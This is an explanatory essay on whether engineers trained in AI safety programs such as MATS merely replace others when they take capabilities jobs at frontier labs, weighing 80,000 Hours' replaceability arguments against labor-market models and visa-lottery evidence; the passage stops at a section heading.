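# Replaceability of safety-trained engineers in the AI capabilities labor market

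## What is the replaceability argument, and where did it come from?

In discussions of career choice, replaceability is how similar a job's output would be if the next most likely candidate held it. In AI safety, the idea is mostly used to defend courses and fellowships that train people for the field. These programs also teach skills that the largest AI companies pay for, and some of the people they train end up making AI models more powerful. Defenders argue that this does little harm because the companies can hire from a vast supply of machine-learning talent and would have filled the jobs anyway.

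### Labs, safety work and training programs

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI models more powerful. In its 2023 review of jobs at leading labs, the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours gave some clear examples, all of which make training very large models more efficient. They were better architectures, optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model as it learns) and hardware, and lower-precision arithmetic. Safety work aims to reduce the chance that AI systems cause serious harm, for example by testing whether a model deceives its users or studying what goes on inside the trained network.

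Training programs for safety work range from introductory courses (BlueDot Impact) through engineering bootcamps (ARENA) to mentored research fellowships (MATS). The skills carry over to capabilities work. To find out whether a model deceives people, an engineer has to train and run models, examine their internals and debug code, which is also a good part of a capabilities engineer's job. 80,000 Hours called the line between the two kinds of work "extremely fuzzy" and pointed out that work to align existing language models also makes them more useful.

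All this is a problem only if faster progress in capabilities is bad. 80,000 Hours thought it probably was, because it leaves less time to deal with the risks. But it also acknowledged that a careful lab that moves fast may keep careless ones out, and that a delay now could make later progress more abrupt, because computing power would keep accumulating in the meantime. The replaceability argument matters to people who think faster progress is bad but still want to run the training programs.

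### From surgeons to bankers

The replaceability argument began outside AI, in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. 80,000 Hours made it one of its founding ideas. In the standard example, you become a surgeon and perform 100 life-saving operations. If you had not taken the job, someone else probably would have, and many of those patients would have lived anyway, so you have probably saved fewer than 100 people. Your true, or counterfactual, impact is the difference between what happens if you take the job and what would have happened if you hadn't.

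Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, turn this into a number. Divide the true impact by the impact the worker appears to have:

$$r = \frac{\text{counterfactual impact}}{\text{apparent impact}}$$

If the surgeon's 100 operations leave only 10 more people alive than there would have been otherwise, r is 10%. Koehler remarked at the time that the scale is inverted, since a fully replaceable worker scores 0 and an irreplaceable one scores 1. Defining r this way lets you multiply a worker's apparent impact by r to get the difference the worker actually makes.

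A low r makes taking a good job less beneficial, but it also makes taking a harmful job less damaging. *The replaceability effect*, an early 80,000 Hours post on unethical industries, applied this reasoning to investment banking, assuming for the sake of argument that banking does harm. It argued that plenty of people want the top jobs, so if you turn one down, someone else will take it. That person will probably care less about ethics than you do and donate far less than the half of your salary that you were planning to give.

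The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave the argument its academic form in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), which imagines a graduate called Sophie. As a charity doctor, Sophie would save ten lives a week, but her replacement would have saved nine, so she would make a difference of one life a week. As an engineer for a petrochemical company, she would contribute to climate change, but her replacement would have caused the same emissions, or perhaps more, because he doesn't share her concern about climate change. Once her donations are counted, her taking the job leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. MacAskill compares this with Bernard Williams's story of Jim, who can save nineteen people by killing one who would die anyway.

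The argument has a weakness that matters for AI. MacAskill counts the quality gap (the difference in output between the person hired and the runner-up) when Sophie is a doctor but ignores it when she is an engineer. If employers choose well, Sophie is also a better petrochemical engineer than the runner-up, and presumably a better engineer helps the company produce more. The same reasoning applies to someone an AI lab picks over the other applicants.

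MacAskill also discusses another of Williams's characters, George, who is offered a job in a chemical weapons factory and knows that the man who would otherwise take it is keener on the work. Williams thought that George's integrity gave him a strong reason to refuse. MacAskill agrees about George but replies that many graduates have no deep commitment against working in oil or finance. That reply is not much use to people who trained for safety work because they fear advanced AI, since they are a lot like George.

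### The correction of 2015

80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, which Benjamin Todd published in July 2015, is partly a clarification and partly an apology. Todd still thought the surgeon argument was good, but he was bothered by how people used it. Some reasoned that they could take a harmful job and ignore the harm because someone else would otherwise do the job. Others talked themselves out of jobs at high-impact nonprofits for the same reason.

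Both groups overlooked that the surgeon example shows that true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. If r is 50%, half of a large harm remains, which is still large. Todd saw several reasons why r might be well above zero. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary. The top candidate may be much better than the next one. The person who would otherwise have had the job does something else, which also counts. Todd had charities in mind, where this last effect is good because the runner-up is free to do good elsewhere, but in a harmful industry it is bad, because a candidate who loses a place at one AI lab to a safety-trained engineer can take a place at another.

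Todd also made a moral objection. Under most theories other than consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, it is wrong to harm someone even if the harm would happen anyway. If a hitman is about to shoot a man, it is still wrong for you to shoot the man first. (MacAskill had declined to defend working as a hitman, a career he called "reprehensible.") Todd's objection does not depend on the size of r. He added that a harmful job could damage your character and reputation, or encourage others to follow.

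It is hard to say how far the hitman case applies to an engineer who makes training runs cheaper. She has no particular victim, intends no harm, and adds to a risk of harm. In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours found it "really unclear" how jobs that advance capabilities fit its own framework for harmful careers, and guessed that recommending them was sometimes right. Still, the objection shows that an act is not permissible merely because someone else would have done it, though that may reduce how much harm the act adds.

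Todd admitted that 80,000 Hours had, in its early days, sometimes presented "a misleadingly simple view" of replaceability, in which a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used it as a "partial defence" of potentially harmful jobs. The banking post fits that description, although it says near the end that "there is still a harm". But when Kuhn complained in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that effective altruists greatly exaggerated the argument, Todd replied in the comments that 80,000 Hours had never claimed that the net harm of a harmful job is zero. In the 2015 apology, Todd worried that the idea had put people off good jobs, but he did not mention anyone it had led into bad ones.

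### The argument reaches safety training

By 2023 some people in AI safety were uneasy about how fast the field was recruiting. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, an influential 2022 memo had opposed "mass movement building" because it would dilute the field's quality. Kidd (2023) replied that May in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, on behalf of MATS, which he co-directed. He addressed three criticisms of programs like MATS: that they produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs, that they feed AI hype and progress by encouraging people who end up in capabilities work, and that they fill the field with naive or deferential views.

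"Claim 2" in the post is that MATS brings people into AI and machine learning who would not otherwise be there, and that this is bad because it furthers capabilities research. Kidd responded mainly by pointing to the scholars' backgrounds. The median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. Mentors generally picked technically strong people who were already involved in the field, so he thought most scholars would have ended up working in AI anyway.

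Kidd also described how MATS tried to keep out people who only wanted a way into the industry. It advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety channels, although for the summer 2023 cohort it advertised more widely, with a Twitter post and a mention on a popular YouTube channel. Applicants had to engage seriously with safety questions, and scholars had to arrive with the background of an introductory safety course. The grants were well below what the median scholar could earn in an industry internship. Kidd argued that even if a few scholars per cohort went into capabilities work, the program would still be worthwhile, because the benefit of one additional safety researcher outweighs the harm of several additional capabilities researchers.

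Kidd claims that the scholar would have been in AI anyway, which differs from the surgeon argument. He doesn't claim that a lab would have hired someone similar in the scholar's place, so his reasoning doesn't depend on the lab's other applicants.

The claim that these people would have "worked in AI anyway" is also weaker than it sounds, because AI includes many kinds of work. Kidd himself discounted the median capabilities researcher because "most do pointless stuff like image generation". If that is right, the part of AI a person would have gone into matters a great deal. Suppose a physics student would have ended up in some harmless area of machine learning, but instead learns to work on large language models through the program and then joins a frontier lab. That student would have worked in AI anyway, but the program would still have made the kind of difference the critics feared. The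 screening answers this case better than the academic background does, since it bears on what people want to do with the training.

### Three claims under one word

So "they're replaceable" can mean at least three things, and in conversation people slide from one to another:

- The entry claim: the trainee would have gone into AI without the program.
- The substitution claim: the lab would have filled the job with someone similar.
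- The size claim: in so large a workforce, one more person is negligible.

A rough formula shows how they fit together. Let p be the chance that the program is the reason a trainee does capabilities work. Let s be the share of her output that remains as a real addition after subtracting what would have been produced without her, which is Todd's r for this job. And let m be the harm done by one worker's whole output. Then the expected harm per trainee is about

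$$p \times s \times m.$$

Each claim amounts to saying that one of these factors is close to zero. One zero is enough to make the whole product vanish, which is why the defense feels so strong. But it has to be close to zero. If p and s are both one half, a quarter of m is left, and whether that is tolerable depends on how bad m is. (The formula is crude. A program might also make someone a better capabilities engineer, or an earlier one, when she would have become one anyway, and p has to stretch to cover that.)

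The entry claim can be true when the substitution claim is false. Suppose a doctoral student in machine learning was always going to apply to labs, and a lab hires everyone who passes its bar. The entry claim is true of him because he would have applied without the training, but the substitution claim is false because the lab would not hire anyone else in his place. The training program is therefore not responsible for the lab's extra engineer, but he is. For an engineer weighing an offer, p is 1, and he cannot excuse himself by pointing out that he would have come without the training.

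In the reverse case, a program persuades a mathematician to give up a career in finance, she changes her mind about safety, and she gets a capabilities job for which fifty other applicants were just as good. The program did bring her into AI, but the lab gained almost nothing by hiring her. In another case, she came because of the program and the lab had no one else to hire, but she is one of several thousand staff and does routine work. The argument can then rely only on the size claim.

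The entry claim needs evidence about what trainees were doing before the program, what they had planned, and ideally what became of similar applicants whom the program turned away. The claim is awkward for the programs' supporters, who usually argue for funding on the grounds that the programs do change careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, reports a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so. Of the 329 respondents, 60% listed a program or organization that the grantmaker's team was funding among the top four influences on their careers, but only 2% named MATS. The 60% figure is probably too high, because the funder ran the survey itself and found some respondents through those organizations.

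The two positions are logically compatible, since a program can move a person from one part of AI to another without bringing anyone new into the field. But the same post quotes Neel Nanda, now a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, who had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street before he tried a year of AI safety internships. He stayed in safety, and the grantmaker picked his story as a success, although the safety community had brought him into AI from outside.

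The size claim needs evidence about how much one more person speeds up a lab's research and whether a few people account for most of the progress. 80,000 Hours came close to making this claim in its 2023 review, which told readers early in their careers that they would probably not have much impact "for good or for bad". That may well be true of most junior staff, but a contribution can be negligible compared with a lab's output and still matter. If a lab had 5,000 workers, the average worker would account for a five-thousandth of what it does, and someone who believes the lab is endangering everyone alive could hardly dismiss a five-thousandth of that danger. Programs also train many people, so their combined contribution would be larger than one worker's.

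The surgeon example illustrates the substitution claim, which is also what people usually have in mind when they talk about the vast pool of talent. Whether the claim holds depends on how labor markets work, and a long queue of applicants is not enough to settle it. The relevant questions are whether the lab would have hired one of those applicants, how much worse that person would have been, and where the person who missed out goes next.

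## What happens when one more trained engineer enters a labor market?

To assess the substitution claim, an economist would first ask how many more people end up working at frontier labs when one more engineer wants to work at one. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) addresses this question for careers in general, using the introductory textbook model of supply and demand. In that model, the answer is always between 0 and 1. An answer of 0 means the newcomer displaces one other person, and 1 means they displace no one.

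### The net addition share

Two elasticities settle the answer. The elasticity of labor demand, e_d, is the percentage by which employers expand their staff when pay falls by 1%. The elasticity of labor supply, e_s, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work shrinks when pay falls by 1%. (Economists usually give the first a minus sign, but here both are positive.)

Imagine N engineers working at the going rate of pay. One more turns up who is willing to work at that rate, so N + 1 people now want N jobs, and pay slips by some tiny fraction x. At the lower pay, employers want N·e_d·x more engineers than before, and N·e_s·x of the engineers would rather do something else. Pay stops falling once these two responses together have absorbed the one extra person:

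$$N e_d x + N e_s x = 1.$$

So x = 1 / (N(e_d + e_s)). The new jobs are the first term on the left. Putting x into it gives the net addition share, the fraction of the extra worker that remains as added employment:

$$a = \frac{e_d}{e_d + e_s}.$$

The result does not depend on the size of the workforce, N. In a larger market, one more engineer changes pay by less, but more people and employers react to the change, and the two effects cancel exactly. A large workforce is therefore not in itself a reason to expect a to be small.

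If e_d = 1 and e_s = 4 in a market of 5,000 engineers who each earn $500,000, one more engineer lowers pay by 0.004%, or $20 a year. Employers create 0.2 of a job, 0.8 of an engineer leaves, and a is 0.2. If engineers are more attached to the work, with e_s = 0.25, a rises to 0.8. If employers have a fixed number of jobs regardless of pay, e_d and a are both 0.

According to 80,000 Hours, the fifth of a job that each newcomer creates is an average. An employer usually ignores a change as small as $20, but occasionally it is already close to hiring one more person, and the newcomer prompts it to do so. If 1,000 extra workers would create 200 jobs, each creates 0.2 jobs in expectation, even if 999 of them seem to change nothing. This reasoning suits training programs well because they send hundreds of people into the market.

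Kuhn used the same fraction but described it as the applicants' share of the gains from someone joining the market, which is a different quantity with the same formula. In reply, Todd estimated that one more worker creates 0.2 to 0.8 jobs, depending on the market. He gave no source for this range, which covers most of the possible values.

Measured elasticities don't narrow the range for a much. 80,000 Hours cites two studies of how many more nurses a single hospital attracts by paying more. One put the elasticity between 1.3 and 3.8, the other at 0.1. With e_d = 1, the highest figure gives an a of 0.21 and the lowest gives 0.91. Nursing is a large, well-documented profession, and 80,000 Hours thought it implausible that a job seeker would ever find such a study of the particular market they were entering.

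### Why a large talent pool isn't enough

In the formula, the size of the talent pool matters only through e_s. The defense requires many people who are good enough for a frontier lab to want them and nearly indifferent between working there and their next best option, so that a small change in pay or in the odds of an offer would change where many of them choose to work.

Suppose 100,000 engineers would like to work at a lab and 2,000 of them could do the job. If nearly all of the 2,000 already work at labs and don't want to leave, supply at that quality is inelastic, and the other 98,000 don't affect it. Supply could also be elastic with a small pool, for example if there were a few thousand strong engineers at trading firms and many of them were undecided about moving to a lab.

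Employers can be short of staff even when many people are applying. *Who Gets Hired?* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2015) models firms that each have a difficult job and an easy one, such as programming and data entry, and interview two workers. Almost anyone can do the easy job, so it is always filled. The difficult job stays vacant when neither applicant can do it, and the firm may then reject one of them despite having a vacancy. The paper reports support from four data sets for the model's prediction that unemployment is concentrated among less able workers and vacancies among more demanding jobs. How scarce the most able AI researchers are is a separate empirical question.

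The two elasticities are hard even to guess for AI labs. Machine-learning skills carry over to finance and the rest of the software industry, which makes supply elastic and *a* small. For this reason, 80,000 Hours expected less than half a job per entrant in banking and consulting. It expected more than half in charities, where people care about the work and stay when pay falls. Many people at AI labs seem to feel that way about AI. 80,000 Hours also suspected that demand in knowledge-based industries responds weakly to pay because there are few substitutes for skilled people, which would lower *a*. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so they have some power to set pay, which raises *a* slightly in the textbook model.

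### When the newcomer is better than the person she displaces

This analysis treats engineers as interchangeable. 80,000 Hours says that its model does so and leaves differences in skill for later work. But labs choose among applicants because they think the applicants differ, and accounting for those differences takes only one more step.

Let q be the newcomer's output and r the output of a worker she displaces. She adds q. With probability 1 − a someone else drops out, and the market loses r. The expected change in output is

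$$q - (1 - a)\,r.$$

If a = 0.2 and both engineers produce 1, output changes by 0.2, the same as the change in head count. If the newcomer is 20% better, so that q = 1.2, the change is 1.2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, twice as large. A modest quality gap can double the change because displacement cancels 0.8 of the newcomer's first unit of output but none of the extra 0.2 she produces.

Dividing by q gives s in the earlier formula, p × s × m. Here s is a third, higher than the fifth estimated from the head count. When jobs are scarce and a is 0, only the quality gap remains, and s is a sixth.

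The runner-up could also be the better engineer. A lab might hire a safety-trained engineer for a capabilities job because she interviews well, then find that she is slower than the runner-up or less keen on the work. With q = 0.9 and a = 0.2, the change in output is only 0.1. 80,000 Hours reported a "gut feeling" that hiring mistakes roughly cancel out. If so, the person a lab picks is on average better than the runner-up, and the quality gap usually weakens the defense.

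### Fixed jobs, flexible jobs and hiring bars

The value of a depends on how a lab decides whom to hire, and there are three simple possibilities. The lab may have a fixed number of jobs, create more jobs as engineers become cheaper (the textbook case), or hire everyone who meets a minimum standard (a hiring bar). The table uses the same engineers as before (q = 1.2, r = 1) and also shows what we would expect to see if a strong candidate turned down an offer.

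| How the lab hires | Net addition share | Change in output | If a strong candidate declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jobs, all of them full | 0 | 0.2 | The runner-up gets the offer |
| More jobs as pay falls (e_d = 1, e_s = 4) | 0.2 | 0.4 | Usually someone else joins, perhaps at slightly higher pay |
| Hiring bar | 1 | 1.2 | Nobody takes her place |

The replaceability argument is strongest when the number of jobs is fixed. The standard examples in 80,000 Hours are training places for British doctors and barristers, because the number of places stays nearly the same however many people apply. Something similar happens when employers deliberately pay more than they need to fill their jobs. A newcomer then doesn't push pay down, so she adds an applicant but no job. This is one plausible explanation for why some companies offer very high salaries and still turn most applicants away.

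But a fixed number of jobs supports the argument only while those jobs are full. If a difficult job has been vacant for months and the newcomer can do it, she displaces nobody, and a is 1 for that hire. Lazear and colleagues also describe "bumping", in which someone who loses a job to a stronger candidate may take a lesser role at the same company. When two strong programmers apply, for example, the firm gives the better one the programming job and assigns the other to data entry. Similarly, an engineer who loses a research job at a lab to a safety-trained rival might join its product team and still make the company's models more useful.

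The replaceability argument is weakest when a firm hires everyone who meets its bar. Kuhn's example was the trading firm Jane Street, which he said grew as fast as it could find people able to do the work, so a new hire didn't take anyone else's place. He granted that this might not be rational, since a firm so short of people should spend more on recruiting. He thought it persisted because good technical people were scarce and firms with high margins can get away with being a bit irrational.

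A commenter on Kuhn's post who signs as Paul, apparently the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, asked how the firm had set its hiring bar. A firm wants to hire anyone who makes it money, and how much money one more person makes it depends on how crowded the whole industry is. The bar should therefore rise gradually as people enter the industry and fall as they leave. A hiring bar may then be just how supply and demand appear from inside a firm. No recruiter turns down one candidate because of another, but as the bar rises, someone who would have barely passed this year is rejected next year.

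There is some evidence that employers raise their hiring standards when more people apply. *Labor Market Tightness and Hiring Outcomes* (Ziegler, 2026) models an employer who meets applicants one at a time and hires the first who clears a threshold. When applicants arrive faster, the employer gains more by waiting for someone better, so it raises the threshold. Ziegler then studied about 1.2 million Austrian job vacancies from 2002 to 2019, using mass layoffs in the same district and sector as a source of extra applicants that the hiring firm had not caused. With more applicants, firms filled vacancies faster, the people they hired stayed longer, and starting pay was lower. The longer stays are consistent with choosier employers, and the lower pay is what the textbook predicts. However, most of these jobs required only compulsory schooling or vocational training. The study also covers only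 vacancies that were filled, so it doesn't show whether firms ended up with more staff.

If a lab's hiring bar rises, the people excluded are those who would barely have passed, so r is low. Suppose 100 strong engineers with q = 1.2 join the market, and labs raise their standards enough to exclude 60 people whose output is 0.8. Then a is 0.4, and each newcomer adds 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.72. In this example, the effect Paul describes reduces the head count added per newcomer by 60%, from 1 to 0.4, but reduces the output added by only 40%, from 1.2 to 0.72.

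80,000 Hours thought hiring bars were rare for junior jobs and more plausible as people specialize. This could matter for training programs, because most of their participants are early in their careers. A new bootcamp graduate may compete for a few entry-level jobs and displace someone almost as good. Five years later, the same person may be a specialist whom a lab would hire immediately.

### What the labs have said about their hiring

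Most of the evidence that would settle the matter is inside the companies. It would help to know whether a lab called the runner-up, kept looking or closed the search each time a strong candidate declined, and whether the number of hires in a quarter follows the number of good applicants or an annual budget. In the 2015 apology at 80,000 Hours, Todd advised applicants to ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, but the answer will cover only one job.

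Public statements only hint at whether a lab would add roles if more good candidates applied. According to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said in July 2026 that the company's unusually specific job titles name the exact harm the job is about, and that this is necessary for recruiting the right candidates. That sounds like hiring into defined posts. A recruiting notice from the company's Safeguards team, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, offers "multiple roles at varying levels of seniority", so two good applicants may not be competing for the same job, but it is unclear from the notice whether the number of roles would grow if ten good people applied. Both statements concern safety jobs, and a lab may well recruit differently for capabilities work.

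Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a livestreamed event in January 2026 that the company as a whole would "hire more slowly but keep hiring", as Tangermann reported in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace*. He said he didn't want to hire aggressively and then find that AI could do much of the work. A company that chooses its pace this way isn't simply hiring everyone who meets a constant standard. But it could slow down either by raising its standard or by fixing the number of jobs, and his remark is consistent with both. None of these statements covers what happens after a refusal.

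### Displacement at one lab and across all of them

Even if a lab would certainly have hired the runner-up in the new engineer's place, the runner-up may now join a rival lab. The first lab then has as many engineers as it would have had anyway, but frontier labs as a group have one more, unless the runner-up displaces another candidate there.

The boundary of the market changes the elasticities too. An engineer can swap one lab for another more easily than she can swap AI for a different industry, so supply to a single company is more elastic than supply to all of them together. In the extreme case that 80,000 Hours describes, where every firm in a perfectly competitive market offers the same job, supply to any one firm is infinitely elastic and a for that firm is 0. Every lab could truthfully say "we would have found someone else" while an additional engineer still increased the total.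 For someone who worries about the pace of AI as a whole, the total is what counts. (Someone who thinks that one lab is much more careful than another will also care about who ends up where.)

When OpenAI hired a head of preparedness, it opened a gap at another company. OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025 with base pay of up to $555,000, and in February Altman announced that it had gone to Dylan Scandinaro, who had been on a safety team at Anthropic, as Tang reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*. The hire moved one person from Anthropic to OpenAI without adding anyone to the two companies combined. If Anthropic then replaced him with someone newly trained, the addition would show up at Anthropic, although OpenAI had advertised the job. This was a safety post, but people doing capabilities work can change companies in the same way.

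Such moves can form a chain, in which case r should describe the person who leaves the labs at the end, not the person the newcomer directly displaces. Suppose three labs have fixed numbers of jobs. A newcomer with an output of 1.2 displaces someone with an output of 1 at lab A. That person moves to lab B and displaces someone with an output of 0.9, who moves to lab C and displaces someone with an output of 0.7. The last person leaves for an online retailer. The labs gain 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, for a total of 0.5. This equals the newcomer's 1.2 minus the 0.7 of the person who left, because the steps in between cancel if each person does equally well at the new lab.

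So even with no new jobs, the frontier has gained two and a half times what lab A gained. The relevant r is the output of whoever leaves frontier AI, and that person may be much less productive than the runner-up for the original job. A chain can also end early, at a lab that has an unfilled job or hires everyone who meets a fixed standard. Then nobody leaves frontier AI, and the newcomer adds the full 1.2, as long as the people who moved are as productive as before.

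The formula also leaves out what the last person displaced does next, which could matter. If he joins a safety nonprofit, the displacement does some good. Adding an engineer may also have effects outside the chain, because engineers who improve a company's products bring in revenue that pays for more engineers. 80,000 Hours did not account for this kind of growth, which could push the true number of people added above one.

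Todd called all this "complicated ripple effects". Kuhn concluded that working out the counterfactual cleanly was "nearly impossible", because employers can't judge applicants well, employees don't know what others earn, and outsiders can't see how firms decide. Paul agreed that the effects were uncertain but objected to Kuhn using that uncertainty to assume that joining a firm means one more person doing the work. He would start from the ordinary economic answer and depart from it only if he clearly understood why it failed.

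Paul seems right about the starting point, but that isn't enough to support the strong form of the defense, which needs s to be close to zero. If a is within Todd's range of 0.2 to 0.8 and the newcomer is 20% better than the person who leaves, s is between one third and five sixths. Kuhn's pessimism applies mainly to single cases. Nobody can follow one engineer's chain through four companies, but researchers can measure an average over many hires if something other than employers' choices, such as a lottery or an accident, determines who arrives and who is lost.

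## What have visa lotteries and sudden deaths shown about replacing skilled workers?

Economists have studied two kinds of chance events that come close to a randomized experiment on replacing skilled workers. In some years the US government allocates work visas by lottery, so chance decides which companies get the foreign worker they picked. Other studies look at employees who die suddenly, leaving their employers to manage without them. None of these studies singles out frontier labs, and most of the data come from before 2012, so each result needs some adjustment before it can be applied to those labs today.

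### The lotteries of 2005 and 2006

The H-1B visa lets an American company employ a skilled foreigner for three years. The company has to name the person when it applies, so a company that loses the lottery is in a similar position to a lab whose chosen candidate turns it down. In the mid-2000s the government took applications in order of arrival until it reached the yearly cap. It held a lottery only among those that arrived on the last day, and nobody knew in advance which day that would be.

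Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, compared winners and losers of the lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007, which took place in 2005 and 2006. They linked 7,243 applications from 2,750 firms to tax records and patents. The odds of winning ranged from 4% in one lottery to 98% in another, and some firms applied for several visas, so the number of visas won is a poor measure of luck. They used "chance wins" instead:

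$$u = w - pn,$$

where n is the number of applications a firm entered, p is the share of all applications that won, and w is the number of visas the firm got. A firm with two applications at 55% odds should expect 1.1 visas. If it wins both, it is 0.9 ahead.

The outcome is the number of other workers at the firm. If that number doesn't change when a firm wins a visa by lottery, the new worker displaced nobody, and if it falls by 1, the firm swapped one person for another. In the December 2021 manuscript, the estimated change is −1.52 for firms with up to 10 employees (95% confidence interval −2.15 to −0.89), −1.36 for firms with up to 30 employees (−2.09 to −0.63), and −2.05 for firms of all sizes (−3.67 to −0.43). These estimates come from median regressions, which describe a typical firm, because a few giant employers dominate the averages. One estimate of the average effect across all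 firms was −12.39, but its interval, from −65.60 to 40.82, is too wide to be informative.

The abstract's estimate that each visa "crowds out about 1.5 other workers" is imprecise. All three intervals include −1, so the results are consistent with one-for-one replacement and are not solid evidence that winning a visa makes a firm smaller. The intervals also all exclude zero, so these firms would have employed someone else without the visa, as the substitution claim predicts.

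Patent data offer some evidence on whether a replacement would have been as good as the visa worker. For the smallest firms, an extra visa changed patenting by 0.026%, with an interval from −0.42% to 0.47%. These firms averaged only 0.023 patents a year, so the narrow interval is weak evidence that there was no quality gap. For firms of all sizes, the interval is wider, from −3.7% to 1.9%. Doran and colleagues also looked only at firms that had patented before, using comparisons with more statistical power than the lotteries, and again found no increase in patenting. That result is more convincing, though a larger sample would be better.

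The lottery results largely reflect the kinds of jobs involved. Most applications for this visa listed the occupation as "systems analysis and programming", and the salaries were closer to those of computer support staff and technicians than to those of software engineers. At the smallest firms, payroll per employee fell by $4,861 for each visa won by lottery (interval $168 to $9,553), as we would expect if the visa worker cost less than the alternative. So the lotteries of 2005 and 2006 mainly show that a company can replace one modestly paid programmer with another. That may also hold for routine software work at a lab, but it is weak evidence about a lab choosing between two people to redesign how its largest model learns.

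### A later lottery with two answers

In April 2007 the government received 123,480 applications in two days for 65,000 visas and entered them all in a lottery. Mahajan, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers*, followed about 20,000 participating firms that together employed 16 million people. Each lottery win raised a firm's total employment by 0.83 workers compared with a firm that lost, and the difference lasted at least five years.

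Doran and colleagues had also looked at the 2007 lottery, as a check on their main results. Adding the visa worker back into their figures puts the two teams on the same scale, where 1 means that the newcomer displaced nobody and 0 means one-for-one replacement:

| Study | Lottery | Firms | Change in total staff per visa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doran and colleagues | 2005–06 | Up to 10 employees | −0.52 (−1.15 to 0.11) |
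| Doran and colleagues | 2005–06 | All sizes | −1.05 (−2.67 to 0.57) |
| Doran and colleagues | 2007 | Up to 10 employees | 0.22 (0.17 to 0.27) |
| Mahajan and colleagues | 2007 | Under 10 employees | About 1 |
| Mahajan and colleagues | 2007 | All sizes | 0.83 |

For small firms in the same lottery, one team finds that each visa adds about 0.2 workers, while the other finds that it adds one. The year and the type of firm can't explain this difference, so much of it must come from the teams' methods.

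The most likely cause is missing data. In 2007 the government returned losing applications without keeping a record, so both teams had to infer who had lost from a preliminary form that firms file with the Department of Labor. The form is free to file and doesn't commit the firm to applying. Doran and colleagues counted about 1.63 forms for every actual application and warned that this could badly bias the result. Mahajan and colleagues dropped firms whose numbers looked implausible. For example, a firm with seven forms and no wins probably didn't submit all seven applications, because each application had a 53% chance of winning and the chance of losing all seven was less than 1%.

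They also obtained real records of wins and losses for the 2020 lotteries. Winning firms again grew, and their number of native workers did not change significantly. This is the best reason to prefer their account. Real records also exist for the 2005 and 2006 lotteries, but only for firms that happened to apply on the last day.

The 0.83 figure is weaker evidence against substitution than it looks, because only about 0.4 of it is graduates (0.3 immigrants and 0.1 natives). Most of the rest is workers without degrees, whom the firm presumably needed more of as it grew. If every win brought in one graduate, each win must also have displaced about 0.6 graduates who would otherwise have worked there.

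Not every lottery win added an immigrant worker to the firm. Some losing firms brought in immigrants by other routes, and some winners' candidates may have taken jobs in other countries. Either would make the effect of winning the lottery smaller than the effect of hiring someone, so 0.4 is probably too low an estimate of the share of hires that are net additions to a firm. Similarly, if a lab hired a candidate in its London office after her American visa fell through, an economist comparing American payrolls might conclude that she was replaceable, even though the lab had hired her.

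A frontier lab is hard to place in these results because it is large and also pays very well. The effect on total employment was much smaller at large firms, which suggests that a company with thousands of staff finds substitutes easily. But the effect was stronger at firms that paid well, relied on skilled staff and had high output per worker, and some of these firms hired more native workers after winning the visa lottery.

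Mahajan and colleagues also found that the person who loses out may already work at the company. Young native graduates who had been at a firm for some time when it won the visa lottery earned 5% less than similar graduates at losing firms and were 3.6% more likely to leave. If something similar happened at a lab, the displaced person would be an experienced employee, who might take her knowledge to a rival.

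### Start-ups that got the person they wanted

*Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High Skilled Labor* (Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner, 2018) looks at what happened to the businesses rather than at head counts, which don't show whether the second choice was as good as the first. Its sample was 1,998 start-ups that had already raised money from investors and applied for visas in fiscal years 2008, 2009, 2014 or 2015, when lotteries decided all the new visas.

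Over the next three years, 49.2% of the start-ups raised more venture capital, went public or sold for at least $25 million. A lottery win rate one standard deviation higher increased the chance of this by 4.66 percentage points, the chance of going public by 0.98 points (from a base of 4.2%) and the number of patents by 6.3%. If these companies could have found someone equally good just as quickly, winning shouldn't have mattered. More than half had applied for only one visa, so a single hire seems to have made a noticeable difference.

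The study by Dimmock and colleagues is open to a serious objection because it also relied on the preliminary forms and used a simple count. Mahajan and colleagues explain how this can bias the results. A start-up might file its forms in February, run out of money in March and never apply for the visas. In the data, it would look like a company that lost the lottery and then failed, which makes winning look more valuable than it was. The start-up results barely changed after controls for earlier funding, industry, city and year, but those controls can't account for trouble that begins after the forms are filed.

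Some of the effect is probably real. With their cleaner measure, Mahajan and colleagues found that firms that won all their visas were 2.5 percentage points more likely to survive than firms that lost them all. *Skilled Immigration Frictions as a Barrier for Young Firms* (2024) also reports that lower win rates make young technology companies less likely to survive.

The type of company may also explain why patents rose at these start-ups but not in the earlier lotteries. Venture-backed start-ups often depend on inventing something, and these offered their visa candidates an average of $85,128 a year. The closest match in AI is a new lab with a few dozen people, where losing one engineer might delay the first model and the next round of funding. At a lab with thousands of staff, nobody could detect one hire's effect on the company's performance, even if the quality gap were just as large.

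### What 34,000 deaths cost German employers

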